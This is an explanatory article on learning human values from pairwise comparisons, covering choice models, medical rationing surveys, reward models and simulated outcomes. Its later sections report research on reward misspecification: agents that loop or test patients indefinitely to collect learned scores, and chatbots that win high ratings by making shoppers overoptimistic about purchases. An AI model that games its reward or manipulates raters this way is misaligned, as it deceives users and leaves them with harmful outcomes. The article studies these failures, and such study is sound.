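# Learning human values from pairwise comparisons of outcomes

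## What it means to learn values by comparing outcomes

To learn human values from pairwise comparisons, researchers show people two options, ask which is better, and repeat the question with many pairs and usually many people. They then fit a mathematical model to the answers to predict the results of comparisons nobody was asked to make. Psychologists, economists and health researchers have used versions of the method for decades, and AI developers now use it to train language models and other systems.

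Suppose a hospital is changing how it allocates donor kidneys, and its planners expect one of two results. In one, 30 people die on the waiting list in a year and the longest wait is six years. In the other, 40 people die and nobody waits longer than four years. Which result is better?

A question of this kind is called a query, and the person who answers it is the respondent. Elicitation means asking people questions to learn what they prefer. An outcome is a state of affairs or course of events that results from what a person, system or institution does, such as the deaths and waits at the hospital. To have a preference is to rank one option above another. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes a person prefers.

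In machine learning, a policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes the usual arrangement in reinforcement learning, in which a designer supplies a reward function that scores what happens, and the system learns a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Developers who learn from comparisons replace the designer's function with a reward model, a network trained to predict how highly people would rate an outcome or behaviour.

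The word "values" is ambiguous. In ordinary speech, values are what a person draws on in a moral dilemma. In economics and AI, the word is nearly a synonym for utility and covers the desirability of anything "from pizza to paradise", as Russell writes in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*. He recommends talking about preferences instead. Comparisons of outcomes yield preferences in this technical sense, and inferring moral values from them requires a further argument.

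### Outcomes, decisions and rules

The hospital could instead show a respondent two patients and ask which of them should get the next kidney, or describe two rules for allocating every kidney and ask which one to adopt. Both are pairwise comparisons, like the query about deaths and waits, but the hospital might learn different values from them.

A hypothetical respondent, asked to compare outcomes, chooses the result with 30 deaths. When asked about patients, she sees A, who joined the list six months ago and has a 30% risk of dying within the year, and B, who has waited five years and has a 20% risk. She chooses B, because five years seems long enough to wait. When asked about rules, she rejects "longest wait first" after reading that people in the poorer of the hospital's two districts tend to join the list late. She wants kidneys to go to the sickest, provided that neither district ends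 up with most of the deaths. She has made no obvious mistake in any of these answers, and each query gave her different facts.

There is also a structural reason why judging a decision differs from judging a rule. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, define a decision rule as a function that assigns to every possible case one of the decisions allowed in that case. A query about A and B concerns the rule's decision in only one case. They switch that decision, hold the rule fixed in all other cases, and measure how much better or worse the whole rule becomes by some standard the person holds. Under the standard "help the patient most likely to die without a kidney", the change is the same whatever happens to everyone else. Under the standard "no district should bear more than its share of the deaths", the change depends on how the rule decides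 other cases. Giving the kidney to a patient from the northern district improves a rule that otherwise favours the south, and worsens a rule that already favours the north. The respondent sees only the two patients, so she has to guess how the rule treats everyone else or ignore it.

Heydari, Meyer and Chabris (2025), in *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical*, measured how often people's answers diverge by asking the same people about patients and about rules. Respondents had one ventilator to give. Patient A had a 25% chance of surviving with it and, if they survived, a life expectancy of 11 years; patient B had a 21% chance and 15 years. (Some respondents also saw a third patient.) Respondents then picked their favourite from a list of hospital policies. Three of these settle the choice unambiguously: give the ventilator to the patient with the best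 chance of survival, the longest life expectancy, or the highest product of the two. A gets the ventilator under the first policy and B under the second. B also gets it under the third, because the product is 3.15 for B and 2.75 for A.

Of the 770 laypeople who favoured one of the three policies, 43% had chosen a patient who would not have received the ventilator under that policy. Among 494 clinicians, the figure was 44%. Choosing between two patients at random would produce a mismatch half the time, so this agreement is weak. Some of the mismatch probably comes from the multiplication, because the rate was lower among people who favoured one of the two single-factor policies, though still 31% for laypeople and 27% for clinicians.

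Heydari and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people construct a preference on the spot from the patients in front of them, and they conclude that hospitals should settle their policies in advance. They also consider the objection that somebody can have a favourite policy and still give weight to others. They reply that a policy is by definition meant for every case, and that few respondents took the option of describing a policy of their own. This reply seems only partly convincing, because someone who picks one item from a list of ten may still value the others, and a second-favourite policy could easily affect a choice between A and B. The districts problem cannot be the explanation, since all three policies depend only on the patients' own figures. On either reading, a researcher who had only the choices between patients would often have inferred the wrong policy.

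The gap does not appear everywhere. In *Discrepancy between Health Care Rationing at the Bedside and Policy Level*, Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2018) gave 573 students the same hypothetical scenarios, framed as bedside decisions for one group and as hospital or health-care policy decisions for the other. Students withheld life-saving treatment in 29.3% of bedside decisions and 35.6% of policy decisions. This difference of about six percentage points is modest next to the one Heydari and colleagues found. For treatments that improve quality of life, the two groups barely differed, at around 55% each. Persson and colleagues describe the earlier evidence as inconclusive.

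A rule such as equal treatment can also conflict with the best outcome. In *Cost-effectiveness analysis in a setting of budget constraints*, Ubel, DeKay and colleagues (1996) asked people to choose between two screening tests for colon cancer on a fixed budget. The cheaper test, given to everyone, would save 1,000 lives. The better test, affordable for only half the population, would save 1,100. Among prospective jurors, 56% recommended the cheaper test, as did 53% of medical ethicists and 41% of experts in medical decision making, and most participants gave equity as their reason. If people had been told only the number of lives saved, few would probably have chosen the smaller number.

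Asking people about rules directly doesn't produce one answer either. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* reviews an Australian study in which members of the public and health professionals ranked principles for allocating organs. The public mostly ranked equity highest, including need and time already waited, while the professionals mostly ranked utility highest, for instance giving the better organs to those with the best predicted survival. In a German interview study, by contrast, patients gave priority to people with a longer life expectancy.

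### Preferences over complete futures

One interpretation of the screening result is that people care about rules in addition to outcomes. Another is that "1,100 lives saved" was an incomplete description of the outcome, because the outcome also includes half the population going without a test.

Russell takes the second idea to its limit by defining human objectives as "preferences among lotteries over complete futures". A complete future is everything that happens from now on, including who dies on the waiting list, who lives, what rule the hospital uses to choose, and how both patients' families react. An outcome defined this way includes the rule, because following a rule is one of the things that happen. A lottery is a set of possible futures, each with a probability. Russell needs lotteries because no action, including a hospital's plan, guarantees its result.

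This definition is an ideal, because nobody can show a respondent a complete future. A real query consists of a few lines of text, a picture or a short video, and the respondent imagines the rest or judges without it. In practice, therefore, queries about outcomes, decisions and rules still differ in which part of the future the respondent sees.

Why think that such preferences could become numbers at all? The standard answer comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 set out conditions of consistency for preferences among lotteries. In modern textbooks there are four:

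- Of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or finds them equally good.
- If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- If B lies between A and C in her ranking, some mixture of chances of A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- If she prefers A to B, she also prefers any lottery containing A to the same lottery with B in its place.

If a person's preferences meet these conditions, there is a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

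The proof also gives a method for finding the numbers. We assign 1 to the best hospital result (30 deaths, longest wait four years) and 0 to the worst (40 deaths, six years). We then offer the respondent a choice between 30 deaths with a six-year wait for certain, and a lottery between the best and worst results. We raise the chance of the best result until she has no preference between the two options. If that happens at 80%, the certain result has a utility of 0.8. Suppose the same procedure gives 0.3 for 40 deaths with a four-year wait. If she is consistent, she will rank a risky plan with even chances of the best and worst results between these two, because its expected utility is 0.5. The choice of 0 and 1 as end points is arbitrary, like the zero on a thermometer, so her 0.8 can't be compared with a neighbour's 0.8.

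An ordinary comparison gives much less information than this method. If a respondent prefers 30 deaths with long waits to 40 deaths with short ones, the researcher learns how the respondent ranks the two outcomes but not how strongly they prefer one to the other. To measure that strength, the researcher has to ask about lotteries or make a statistical assumption about how often people waver between options they value similarly.

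The theorem also applies only to people whose preferences meet its four conditions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not show that real people meet them, or that what people prefer is good. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes the theorem as permitting designers to build numerical models of preference, and lists reasons to doubt that this holds for real people. Researchers on human–computer interaction have argued that a numerical model may miss some of the preferences that matter, and biology, psychology and culture shape people's decisions in ways that would not affect a perfectly rational agent. A later book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), repeats the argument and adds that preferences change constantly with experience. Russell concedes that preferences change, and asks whether a machine should serve the person of 2022,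 the person of 2035, or some average. The four conditions cannot settle this question because they concern one set of preferences at one time.

### Why people try comparisons

The case for learning values from comparisons starts with the difficulty of writing them down. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues that outside the laboratory people have very little chance of specifying a machine's objective completely and correctly. For example, a planner who tells a system to minimise deaths on the waiting list unintentionally rewards it for taking the sickest patients off the list. To fix the objective, the planner would need an exchange rate between deaths and years of waiting, and another for fairness between districts, and few people could state either. Russell concludes that because people cannot necessarily articulate their values, machines must be built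 to learn them.

Recognising the better of two results is easier. Most people shown the emptied waiting list beside an honest one would know at once which they preferred, as long as the description included how the list got shorter. *Understanding the Preferences and Considerations of the Public Towards Risk‐Stratified Screening* provides some direct evidence on how easy such comparisons are, from interviews in which people thought aloud while comparing two programmes for colorectal cancer screening. They typically looked first for the number of deaths prevented, and felt that a tangible outcome like this made the programmes easier to evaluate. But they also let that number override their reservations about the programmes and seldom traded it against anything else, so the comparison was easy partly because they ignored most of the information.

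Comparisons are only one kind of evidence about preferences. Russell's list includes choices, inaction, commands, requests and social structures. The advantage of comparisons is that a researcher can choose which options to pair and can collect thousands of answers in the same form.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone published a statistical account of paired judgements in 1927. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave a formula based on differences between scores, which much later work uses. Economists built discrete-choice methods on similar ideas, and these methods spread to transport, marketing, political science and health care. From 2017, machine-learning researchers trained deep neural networks on human comparisons of short clips of behaviour, and later applied the technique to language models. Flanigan and Si list studies that use human judgements to design rules for allocating kidneys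 and distributing donated food, which is close to the hospital's problem.

Whether the method deserves a larger role than that depends on three questions. The first is whether it can scale to larger decisions. A few hundred queries may be enough for a kidney rule with four or five relevant facts, but a plan for a whole health system has far more possible results than anyone could compare, and many of them are hard to judge even with time and help. The second is whether the answers are stable, informed and about the thing the researcher meant to ask. The ventilator experiment is a reason for caution on this point. The third is what authority the answers have. Even if a model predicted perfectly which hospital plan most people would choose, a patient who loses her place in the queue under that plan could still ask why the prediction should bind her.

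## Turning choices into a scale of value

A single choice shows which of two options a person prefers, but not by how much. Thurstone used inconsistency in people's answers to estimate the difference. People waver and disagree when two options are close in value, but nearly everybody gives the same answer when one is far better. The share of answers in favour of an option can therefore be used to measure how far apart the two are in value.

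### From scores to choices and back

Suppose the hospital has three plans for allocating kidneys, A, B and C, and describes each to respondents by the deaths and waits it would lead to. The model assigns these outcomes the scores a, b and c. Whenever a respondent judges an outcome, random error, or noise, pushes her impression of its score up or down. She picks whichever outcome seems better at that moment. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, attribute such errors to causes including limited attention, changes of mood and misread questions. If the noise behaves the same way for every outcome, the chance that she picks A over B depends only on the difference a − b. The chance is one half when the scores are equal and approaches one as a rises further above b.

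An exact formula requires an assumption about the noise. Thurstone assumed that the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The difference between two independent normal errors is also normal, which gives

P(A over B) = Φ((a − b) / (σ√2))

where σ is the standard deviation of one error and Φ(z) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of z. Bradley and Terry's formula uses the logistic curve instead:

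P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Under this formula, the odds of choosing A over B are e^(a − b) to 1, so the score difference is the natural logarithm of the odds. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* that one can derive the formula by replacing Thurstone's normal errors with errors from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that produces slightly more extreme errors. AI developers use the same formula for reward models. In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture on training language models, Lambert writes it with a network's outputs in place of a and b.

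The researcher has to infer the scores from real respondents' choices. The standard method is to find the scores that make the observed answers most probable. These scores minimize the loss, which is the sum of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the answers. An answer to which the model gave a probability of 80% adds 0.22 to the loss, and one to which it gave 20% adds 1.61, so confident mistakes increase the loss much more than correct predictions do.

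Suppose the hospital collects ten answers comparing A with B, and eight favour A. If the model gives A a 50% chance, the total loss is 6.93. At 95%, the loss is 6.40, because the two answers for B add 3.00 each. The loss is lowest, at 5.00, when the model's probability matches the observed 80%. The odds are then 4 to 1, so a − b = ln 4 = 1.39. If six of ten answers favour B over C, then b − c = ln 1.5 = 0.41.

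Nobody has yet compared A with C. The model adds the two differences, which means multiplying the odds to get 4 × 1.5 = 6. It therefore predicts that people will choose A over C with probability 6/7, or about 0.86. Thurstone's curve gives the same figure to two decimal places.

Cousins and colleagues use the term "weak transitivity" for the assumption that the probability of choosing A over C is a function of the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C. This assumption lets researchers predict comparisons that nobody has made. With ten outcomes, for example, only nine score differences are needed to predict the choices for all 45 pairs.

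### When the answers do not fit

Suppose the hospital also asks ten people about A and C, and they split evenly. (Some may have been undecided and picked at random, which a forced choice would hide.) No set of three scores can reproduce shares of 80% for A over B, 60% for B over C and 50% for A over C, because the first two imply 86% for the third. The scores with the lowest loss put A 0.69 above B and C 0.14 above B. They predict 67% for A over B, 47% for B over C and 63% for A over C. C scores above B, although six out of ten people preferred B to C, because the order of Bradley–Terry scores depends only on total wins when people have compared every pair equally often. A has 13 wins, C has 9 and B has 8.

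With only ten people answering, a mismatch this large between the model and the answers would occur by chance about one time in eight even if the model were correct, so the hospital could reasonably keep the model and ask more people. If the same percentages came from a hundred answers per pair, the probability would be about one in a million, and the hospital would have to conclude that one score per plan does not describe how people choose. Respondents might, for example, compare A with B on deaths and A with C on waiting times.

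A cycle is a more severe failure. Suppose that seven of ten people choose plan A over B, seven choose B over C, and seven choose C over A. This can happen when people attend to something different in each pair. Ten people whose individual rankings are consistent but differ from one another can come close, with majorities of seven, seven and six. In the full cycle, every plan wins ten of its 20 comparisons, so the best fit gives all three the same score. The model then predicts an even split for every pair, although 70% of respondents chose the same plan in each. Someone who sees only the scores cannot tell this cycle from real indifference among the plans.

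Alternatively, the researcher can look for the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers. Here the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B each contradict 13 of the 30 answers, so the researcher would have to choose among them arbitrarily. In this symmetrical case, equal scores seem to reflect the answers better. Scores compare less well with rankings when the cycle is uneven. The table shows an uneven cycle and the even split described above.

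| | Even split | Uneven cycle |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| B over C | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| A over C | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Total wins for A, B, C | 13, 8, 9 | 13, 8, 9 |

The totals are the same, so the fitted scores are too, and C again ranks above B. In the uneven cycle, that order contradicts 14 answers. The ranking A, B, C contradicts only ten, because it goes against the narrow majority for C over A but agrees with the two large ones. Choosing the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers has drawbacks too. It gives an order without distances, and it quickly becomes impractical because 20 outcomes have more than two quintillion possible rankings, and no known method is guaranteed to find the best one quickly as the list grows. Fitting scores remains easy at almost any size, which probably explains much of its popularity. Whichever method researchers use, they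 should compare its predictions with the shares for each pair before trusting the result.

### The zero point and the unit

The zero point is one of two things that remain undetermined even when the answers fit the model perfectly. Adding 5 to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, so the model's predictions stay the same. The arbitrary zero point is harmless when people compare whole outcomes, because only the differences matter for choosing among them.

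The zero point matters when a system adds up scores from every step of a task. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple game in which a vehicle loses one point per step until it reaches its goal. If we add two points to every step, the totals of two equally long clips rise by the same amount, so the model predicts the same answers as before. But the vehicle now gains a point per step, and the best strategy is never to reach the goal. Comparisons of equally long clips cannot show which of the two reward functions is correct.

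The unit is also arbitrary, and in practice it depends on how noisy the answers are. One point on the Bradley–Terry scale is the gap at which 73% of answers favour the better option. Suppose the hospital repeats its survey with tired respondents, and the share choosing A over B falls from 80% to 67%. The fitted gap halves, from 1.39 to 0.69, though neither plan has changed.

This makes it risky to read a score difference as strength of preference. If a plan is identical to A except that one fewer patient dies, nearly everyone will prefer it to A because the improvement is obvious. The model will therefore put a large gap between the two, perhaps larger than the gap between A and B. If all ten respondents prefer the new plan, no finite gap minimizes the loss, which keeps falling as the gap widens. Researchers can prevent this by adding a penalty for large scores, but their choice of penalty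 then determines how large the gap is. Chen and Liu also note that when the answers come from many people, the error term represents differences between individuals, and eight votes out of ten for A may mean that eight people find A slightly better and two find it much worse.

The method would work less well if people made no mistakes. Knox and colleagues give the example of a safe action worth 0 and a risky one with equal chances of a prize or a loss of 10. The risk is worth taking if the prize is worth 11, but not if it is worth 9. In both cases, a person who compares the three results without error will rank the prize first, the safe result second and the loss last. Her answers give only this order, so they cannot be used to determine whether she should take the risk.

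### Asking about gambles

Queries about gambles address this. The hospital offers a choice between plan B for certain and a gamble that gives plan A with some probability and plan C otherwise. If we give C a utility of 0 and A a utility of 1, the gamble's expected utility equals the probability of A. The standard method looks for the probability at which a respondent has no preference, and assumes that she answers without error. Chen and Liu drop that assumption by fixing the two ends of the utility scale, adding noise to the expected utility of each option, and estimating the size of the noise separately.

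For instance, if eight of ten answers favour B when the gamble has a 20% chance of A, and four of ten favour B when the chance is 50%, then B's advantage is u − 0.2 in the first query and u − 0.5 in the second, where u is B's utility. These advantages, divided by the noise, must equal ln 4 and −ln 1.5. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.3 / noise = 1.79, so the noise is about 0.17 and u is about 0.43. If respondents were twice as noisy, the shares would be about 67% and 45%, but u would still be 0.43, so the unit no longer depends on how carefully people answer. The ordinary comparisons placed B only 23% of the way from C to A (0.41 out of 1.79), compared with 43% here, but both figures could be correct because they measure different things.

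This kind of question is harder to answer because the respondent has to weigh probabilities as well as deaths and waits. Chen and Liu cite evidence that people are consistent in only about 75–85% of risky choices. The calculation also assumes that the respondent treats probabilities as the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions require. Someone who thinks it wrong to gamble with patients' lives may choose B over a gamble with very good odds, which would make the calculated utility of B too high. Chen and Liu reduce the number of answers needed by assuming that utility rises with the outcome at a decreasing rate, which is plausible for money, and they test the method on a simulated investor. Hospital plans have no such natural ordering, so a real survey about them would probably need more questions.

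Another option is to ask people how strongly they prefer one outcome to another. Jonas, a statistician who surveyed such methods on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of asking how many times worse it would be to lose an arm than a leg, and expects people to find this harder than saying which is worse. Respondents can instead mark an option as slightly or much better. According to Lambert, Anthropic used an eight-point scale of this kind for early Claude models, but almost all developers discard the strength of preference by reducing the data to "chosen" and "rejected" before fitting the Bradley–Terry model.

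### People who use shortcuts

If there are only three plans, the researcher can give each its own score. With thousands of possible patients or plans, the researcher has to calculate the score from a description of each one, usually by multiplying each fact by a weight and adding the results. This assumes that respondents consider every fact and that each fact affects their choice in proportion to its size.

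Interviews on kidney allocation suggest that many people use simpler methods. Cousins and colleagues describe participants who cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many, and others who chose the patient favoured by more facts. To capture such shortcuts, they built a two-stage model. It first transforms each fact separately, for instance by turning the number of dependents into "some" or "none", and then combines the results with a rule such as Bradley–Terry.

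They fitted this two-stage model to the answers of 55 people who had chosen between pairs of hypothetical kidney patients. For one participant, the step from no dependents to one mattered far more than the step from one to two, and the years of life that a transplant would add mattered only if the patient had no dependents. An ordinary weighted sum showed neither pattern, but it predicted the participant's remaining answers almost as well, with 76% correct against 78% for the two-stage model. Across all participants, the two models' accuracies were within about a percentage point of each other.

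A model can therefore predict choices well and still assign the wrong scores. For example, a respondent might give one point to any patient with dependents, however many there are. A straight line fitted to patients with zero, one, two and three dependents gives each dependent 0.3 points. It undervalues the first dependent, who is worth a full point to her, and puts a patient with three dependents 0.6 points ahead of a patient with one, though she sees no difference between them. The error may rarely show in a survey with mixed cases. But a hospital that used the scores to rank a real waiting list could give kidneys to parents of large families instead of patients who would live longer after a transplant, which the respondent would not approve of.

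It is less clear whether a system should copy the shortcut once researchers have found it. Cousins and colleagues think a model that guides future decisions should leave out some shortcuts, such as those people adopt when tired, and suggest replacing them with a rule the person accepts. This is sensible, but the scores then no longer come from the choices alone.

### People who judge the actions

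The other error concerns comparisons of events over time, such as two short clips of a vehicle driving. The usual model assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards collected in it. Knox and colleagues think people respond more to what they call regret, which is how far the actions in the clip fell short of the best available. If a vehicle loses one point with every step, two clips of two steps have the same partial return, even when one vehicle drives towards its goal and the other drives away. Most viewers would surely prefer the first.

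To test this, they taught people a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Players lost a point or two with each move, gained 50 for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding those who had misunderstood the game, Knox and colleagues had 1,812 answers from 50 people. The regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the answer a person gave, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for coin tossing (average losses per answer of 0.57, 0.62 and 0.69). The regret model is better, but neither model closely describes how people choose. With large sets of answers, both models led to near-optimal driving, and the advantage of the regret model was clearest when answers were scarce.

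*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people judge by regret but the researcher assumes they judge by partial return, the fitted scores measure how much worse each action is than the best action in the same situation, rather than its reward. The best action scores 0 and the rest score below 0. A system that maximises these scores still behaves correctly, and often learns faster, because each step's score immediately shows whether that step was a mistake.

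This result depends on the best action scoring exactly 0 in every situation. The choices do not guarantee that, because they do not determine the zero point. If the estimates are slightly too high, a vehicle can gain points by driving in circles and will never finish. If they are too low, it will end the task as soon as possible, even when it should continue. Treating the estimates as rewards changed performance in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and 73 of those changes were in the predicted direction.

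Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, assume that people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus those they expect to follow. For example, someone may choose vegetables over ice cream because she expects to be healthier later. A system that takes her choice as a sign of enjoyment will wrongly infer that she enjoys vegetables more, and so will score a means to something good as if it were good in itself.

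Their example has three states, which can be put in hospital terms. Waiting for a kidney is worth 0 per week, testing a patient before surgery is worth −1, and a transplant is worth 20. After every transplant, the hospital waits 15 weeks on average for the next kidney. Its best policy is to test and operate whenever a kidney arrives, which averages 1.1 points a week. If people compare single steps but also count what they expect to follow, the learned scores are about 0 for waiting, 16.8 for testing and 18.9 for a transplant. A system that maximises these scores will test patients every week and never operate. This earns 16.8 points a week by the learned scores, compared with about 2 for operating, but its true value is −1 a week, the worst possible.

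The two results differ because Knox and colleagues score actions, while Marklund and colleagues score states. Another week of testing is a bad action when surgery is possible, but a system that scores states collects the same score again for every week it stays in one. Marklund and colleagues prove their result only for a small example and concede that their definition of mixing means with ends is probably too strict for real cases. The result is still a serious warning, because in the example even a slight mixture is enough to cause the problem when the final reward is large and rare.

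One response is to bring people's answers closer to the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) found that showing people the regret or partial return of each clip moved their answers towards whichever quantity they saw. Training people to calculate the quantity also worked, and rewording the question worked in some settings. However, people trained to judge by regret did not keep doing so in a new game, possibly because the training had tired them. People trained to judge by partial return did keep doing so, but their answers in the original game led to comparatively poor driving.

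The alternative is to correct the model. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), Marklund and Van Roy change the formula for a person's choice to include the rewards she expects after the clip. They show that a system can then infer her goals even if her expectations are wrong. In later work with Infanger, they warn that perfectly separating means from ends may be too difficult in practice.

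## Showing people outcomes that have not happened

When a clip ends early, viewers have to guess what follows, and their guesses affect their answers. Researchers can reduce the guesswork by showing more of the future, but usually that future has not happened yet. A hospital cannot run two kidney plans for ten years each and then ask people which outcome they prefer, because patients would die under the worse plan. A carmaker cannot stage fatal crashes to find out how people rate them. Even long records contain few examples of rare events. Someone therefore has to describe or simulate the outcome, and respondents judge the description or simulation.

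### An unlimited simulator

In *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah discusses learning a utility function that captures what people care about, so that a system maximising it could improve the world more than people could by themselves. Shah considers the extreme case by assuming that researchers can put a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of their life so far, and see what they do. The hospital could then let a respondent live through ten years on the waiting list under each of the two plans, believing each time that the experience was real.

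The assumption is deliberately unrealistic because Shah wants to know whether researchers could define what a system should do if they had unlimited data and computing power. He therefore sets aside the risks that the system acts on its estimate of the utility function too early, that the estimate fails in unfamiliar situations, and that the fitting procedure settles on a poor solution. A perfect simulator would also remove doubt about whether the plan would turn out as shown.

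In the comments, Wei Dai raises a problem with even this ideal case. Different life experiences would make someone a different person with different values, so their behaviour across many simulated lives may not fit one utility function. Someone who remembers ten years of dialysis could rank the plans differently from the person who entered the simulation. Shah suggests keeping the person's real memories and adding false ones only from the present onwards. But he concedes that if values depend this much on experience, any attempt to find a person's true utility function will fail. Dai suggests first learning how people want their lives to go while they work out their values, and then using only their behaviour in lives of that kind. Shah replies that this assumes people are not mistaken about how they want their lives to go.

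The objection matters less for a ten-second clip, which hardly changes the viewer's values. But she also learns very little from it about spending ten years on a waiting list.

### Building a simulator and choosing what to show

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a method called ReQueST, which starts by recording a system as it acts at random. The researchers then train a network on these recordings to predict what each action leads to. This network is a learned simulator, also called a world model. Random actions can be dangerous, so Reddy and colleagues suggest using safe demonstrations by people instead, although they did not do so in their experiments.

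A search program then uses the simulator to make up new clips. It looks for clips that do best on one of four criteria:

- Several reward models, trained on the same answers, disagree about the clip as much as possible.
- The predicted reward is as high as possible, which reveals bad behaviour that the reward model mistakes for good.
- The predicted reward is as low as possible, which provides examples of danger.
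- The clip is as different as possible from those the user has already judged.

The user labels each step of a clip as good, neutral or unsafe. The program retrains the reward models on all the labels so far, makes new clips, and repeats the cycle until the user is satisfied with what the models score as good and bad. The system acts in the real environment only after this, using the simulator to plan ahead and picking the actions with the highest predicted reward.

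Reddy and colleagues tested this on a simple navigation task, in which a point has to reach a goal and avoid a trap. The point started far from the trap in training but close to it in the test. The first demonstrations moved up and to the right towards the goal, so the reward model wrongly scored positions beyond the goal as good. The search for high predicted rewards produced clips in the far corner, and the reward model stopped making this mistake after the user labelled them neutral. By the end, the reward model identified every unsafe position, and the system never entered the trap. With methods that let the user label only positions visited in training, the reward model identified none of the unsafe positions, and the resulting systems failed 75% of the time.

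This result provides little evidence about learned simulators, because Reddy and colleagues programmed the rules of movement by hand for this task, and each query showed a single jump to a position that the search program could choose freely. The advantage came from asking about places the system had not visited. When the starting point stayed the same in the test, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes did worse.

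Car racing was a harder test because the simulator had to learn from images. ReQueST again did better than the alternatives, which rarely left the road and so collected few examples of unsafe driving. Removing the search for low predicted rewards hurt performance most. Results were best when the search was restricted to clips that were possible according to the simulator. Without this restriction, it produced clips that would teach the reward model more if labeled correctly but were hard to interpret.

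In these experiments, a program that knew the true rewards, not a person, supplied the labels, which were categories rather than comparisons. The experiments therefore show that the search finds useful clips when the labels are correct, but they don't show that people can label such clips correctly.

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested the method with human raters. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring a three-dimensional arena with three apples to collect, while trying not to fall off its edge. Rahtz and colleagues trained a simulator on recordings of these sessions. Contractors then spent ten hours judging 700 short clips from the simulator by drawing a curve that showed how well the system was doing at each moment. Collecting the simulator's training data took 16 times as many contractor hours as judging its clips.

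The resulting system collected two of the three apples on average. A standard reinforcement-learning system collected all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST led to three to 20 times fewer unsafe acts during training, and the unsafe acts that remained were all mistakes contractors made while exploring. When contractors used simple labels instead of curves, the system barely collected one apple. Only about ten of the first 500 clips showed an apple being collected, which illustrates how little a random set of clips reveals about rare outcomes.

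These contractors still rated single clips. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) returned to car racing and asked real users to compare clips. They argue that ReQueST's search is slow and keeps the user waiting through many rounds. In their method, the user drives in the simulator for a few minutes and can crash without consequences. A program cuts pairs of clips from these drives. The user then chooses the better clip in each pair and can give safety as the reason.

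The user's reason for a preference changes what the reward model learns. The researcher can treat an ordinary preference as a 75% chance of choosing the better clip and a preference based on safety as a 100% chance, which pushes the two clips' scores further apart. The reason adds information about how strong the preference is, although the researcher decides how much each reason counts. Comparisons led to substantially better driving than other kinds of feedback. Safety reasons made the driving safer, but sometimes worsened performance or another aspect of safety. Clips from a few minutes of driving cover only the situations the user happens to create, whereas ReQueST searches for the reward model's mistakes.

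Researchers can also infer comparisons from what people do when they see a forecast. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), a person watches the system's predicted path and takes control if it looks unsafe. The method treats the intervention as a preference for the person's action over the system's, both now and in several predicted future states. Extending the preference further ahead yields more training data from each intervention, but it assumes she would make the same choice in situations she may not have considered.

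### Judging advice by its consequences

The value of advice also depends on what happens later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise shoppers who wanted a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, but could not see the products' features. Developers usually collect ratings straight after a conversation, when the rater can only predict how the purchase will turn out, so a chatbot can earn a high rating by making the rater too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues instead used a language model to simulate the shopper's decision and its result, then collected the judgement. They call this hindsight simulation.

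A language model also stood in for the human raters during training. It compared pairs of conversations, and Liang and colleagues trained one set of chatbots on its immediate judgements and another on its judgements in hindsight. They scored the customer's true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,500 when $1,000 would have been enough scored 0.67.

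In one simulated test, training on immediate judgements produced an average rating of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, and a true utility of −0.71. With hindsight, the rating was only 0.41, but the utility rose to 0.18. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in the two ways:

| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
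| Rating after buyers learned whether the product was suitable (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' ratings after the conversation are nearly the same, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have no reason to prefer either one. This is good evidence that the timing of a judgement matters. It is weaker evidence that people can judge simulated futures, because the buyers in this study learned the actual facts about the product. It is also much easier to check whether a television has 8K resolution than to predict what a kidney plan will do in ten years.

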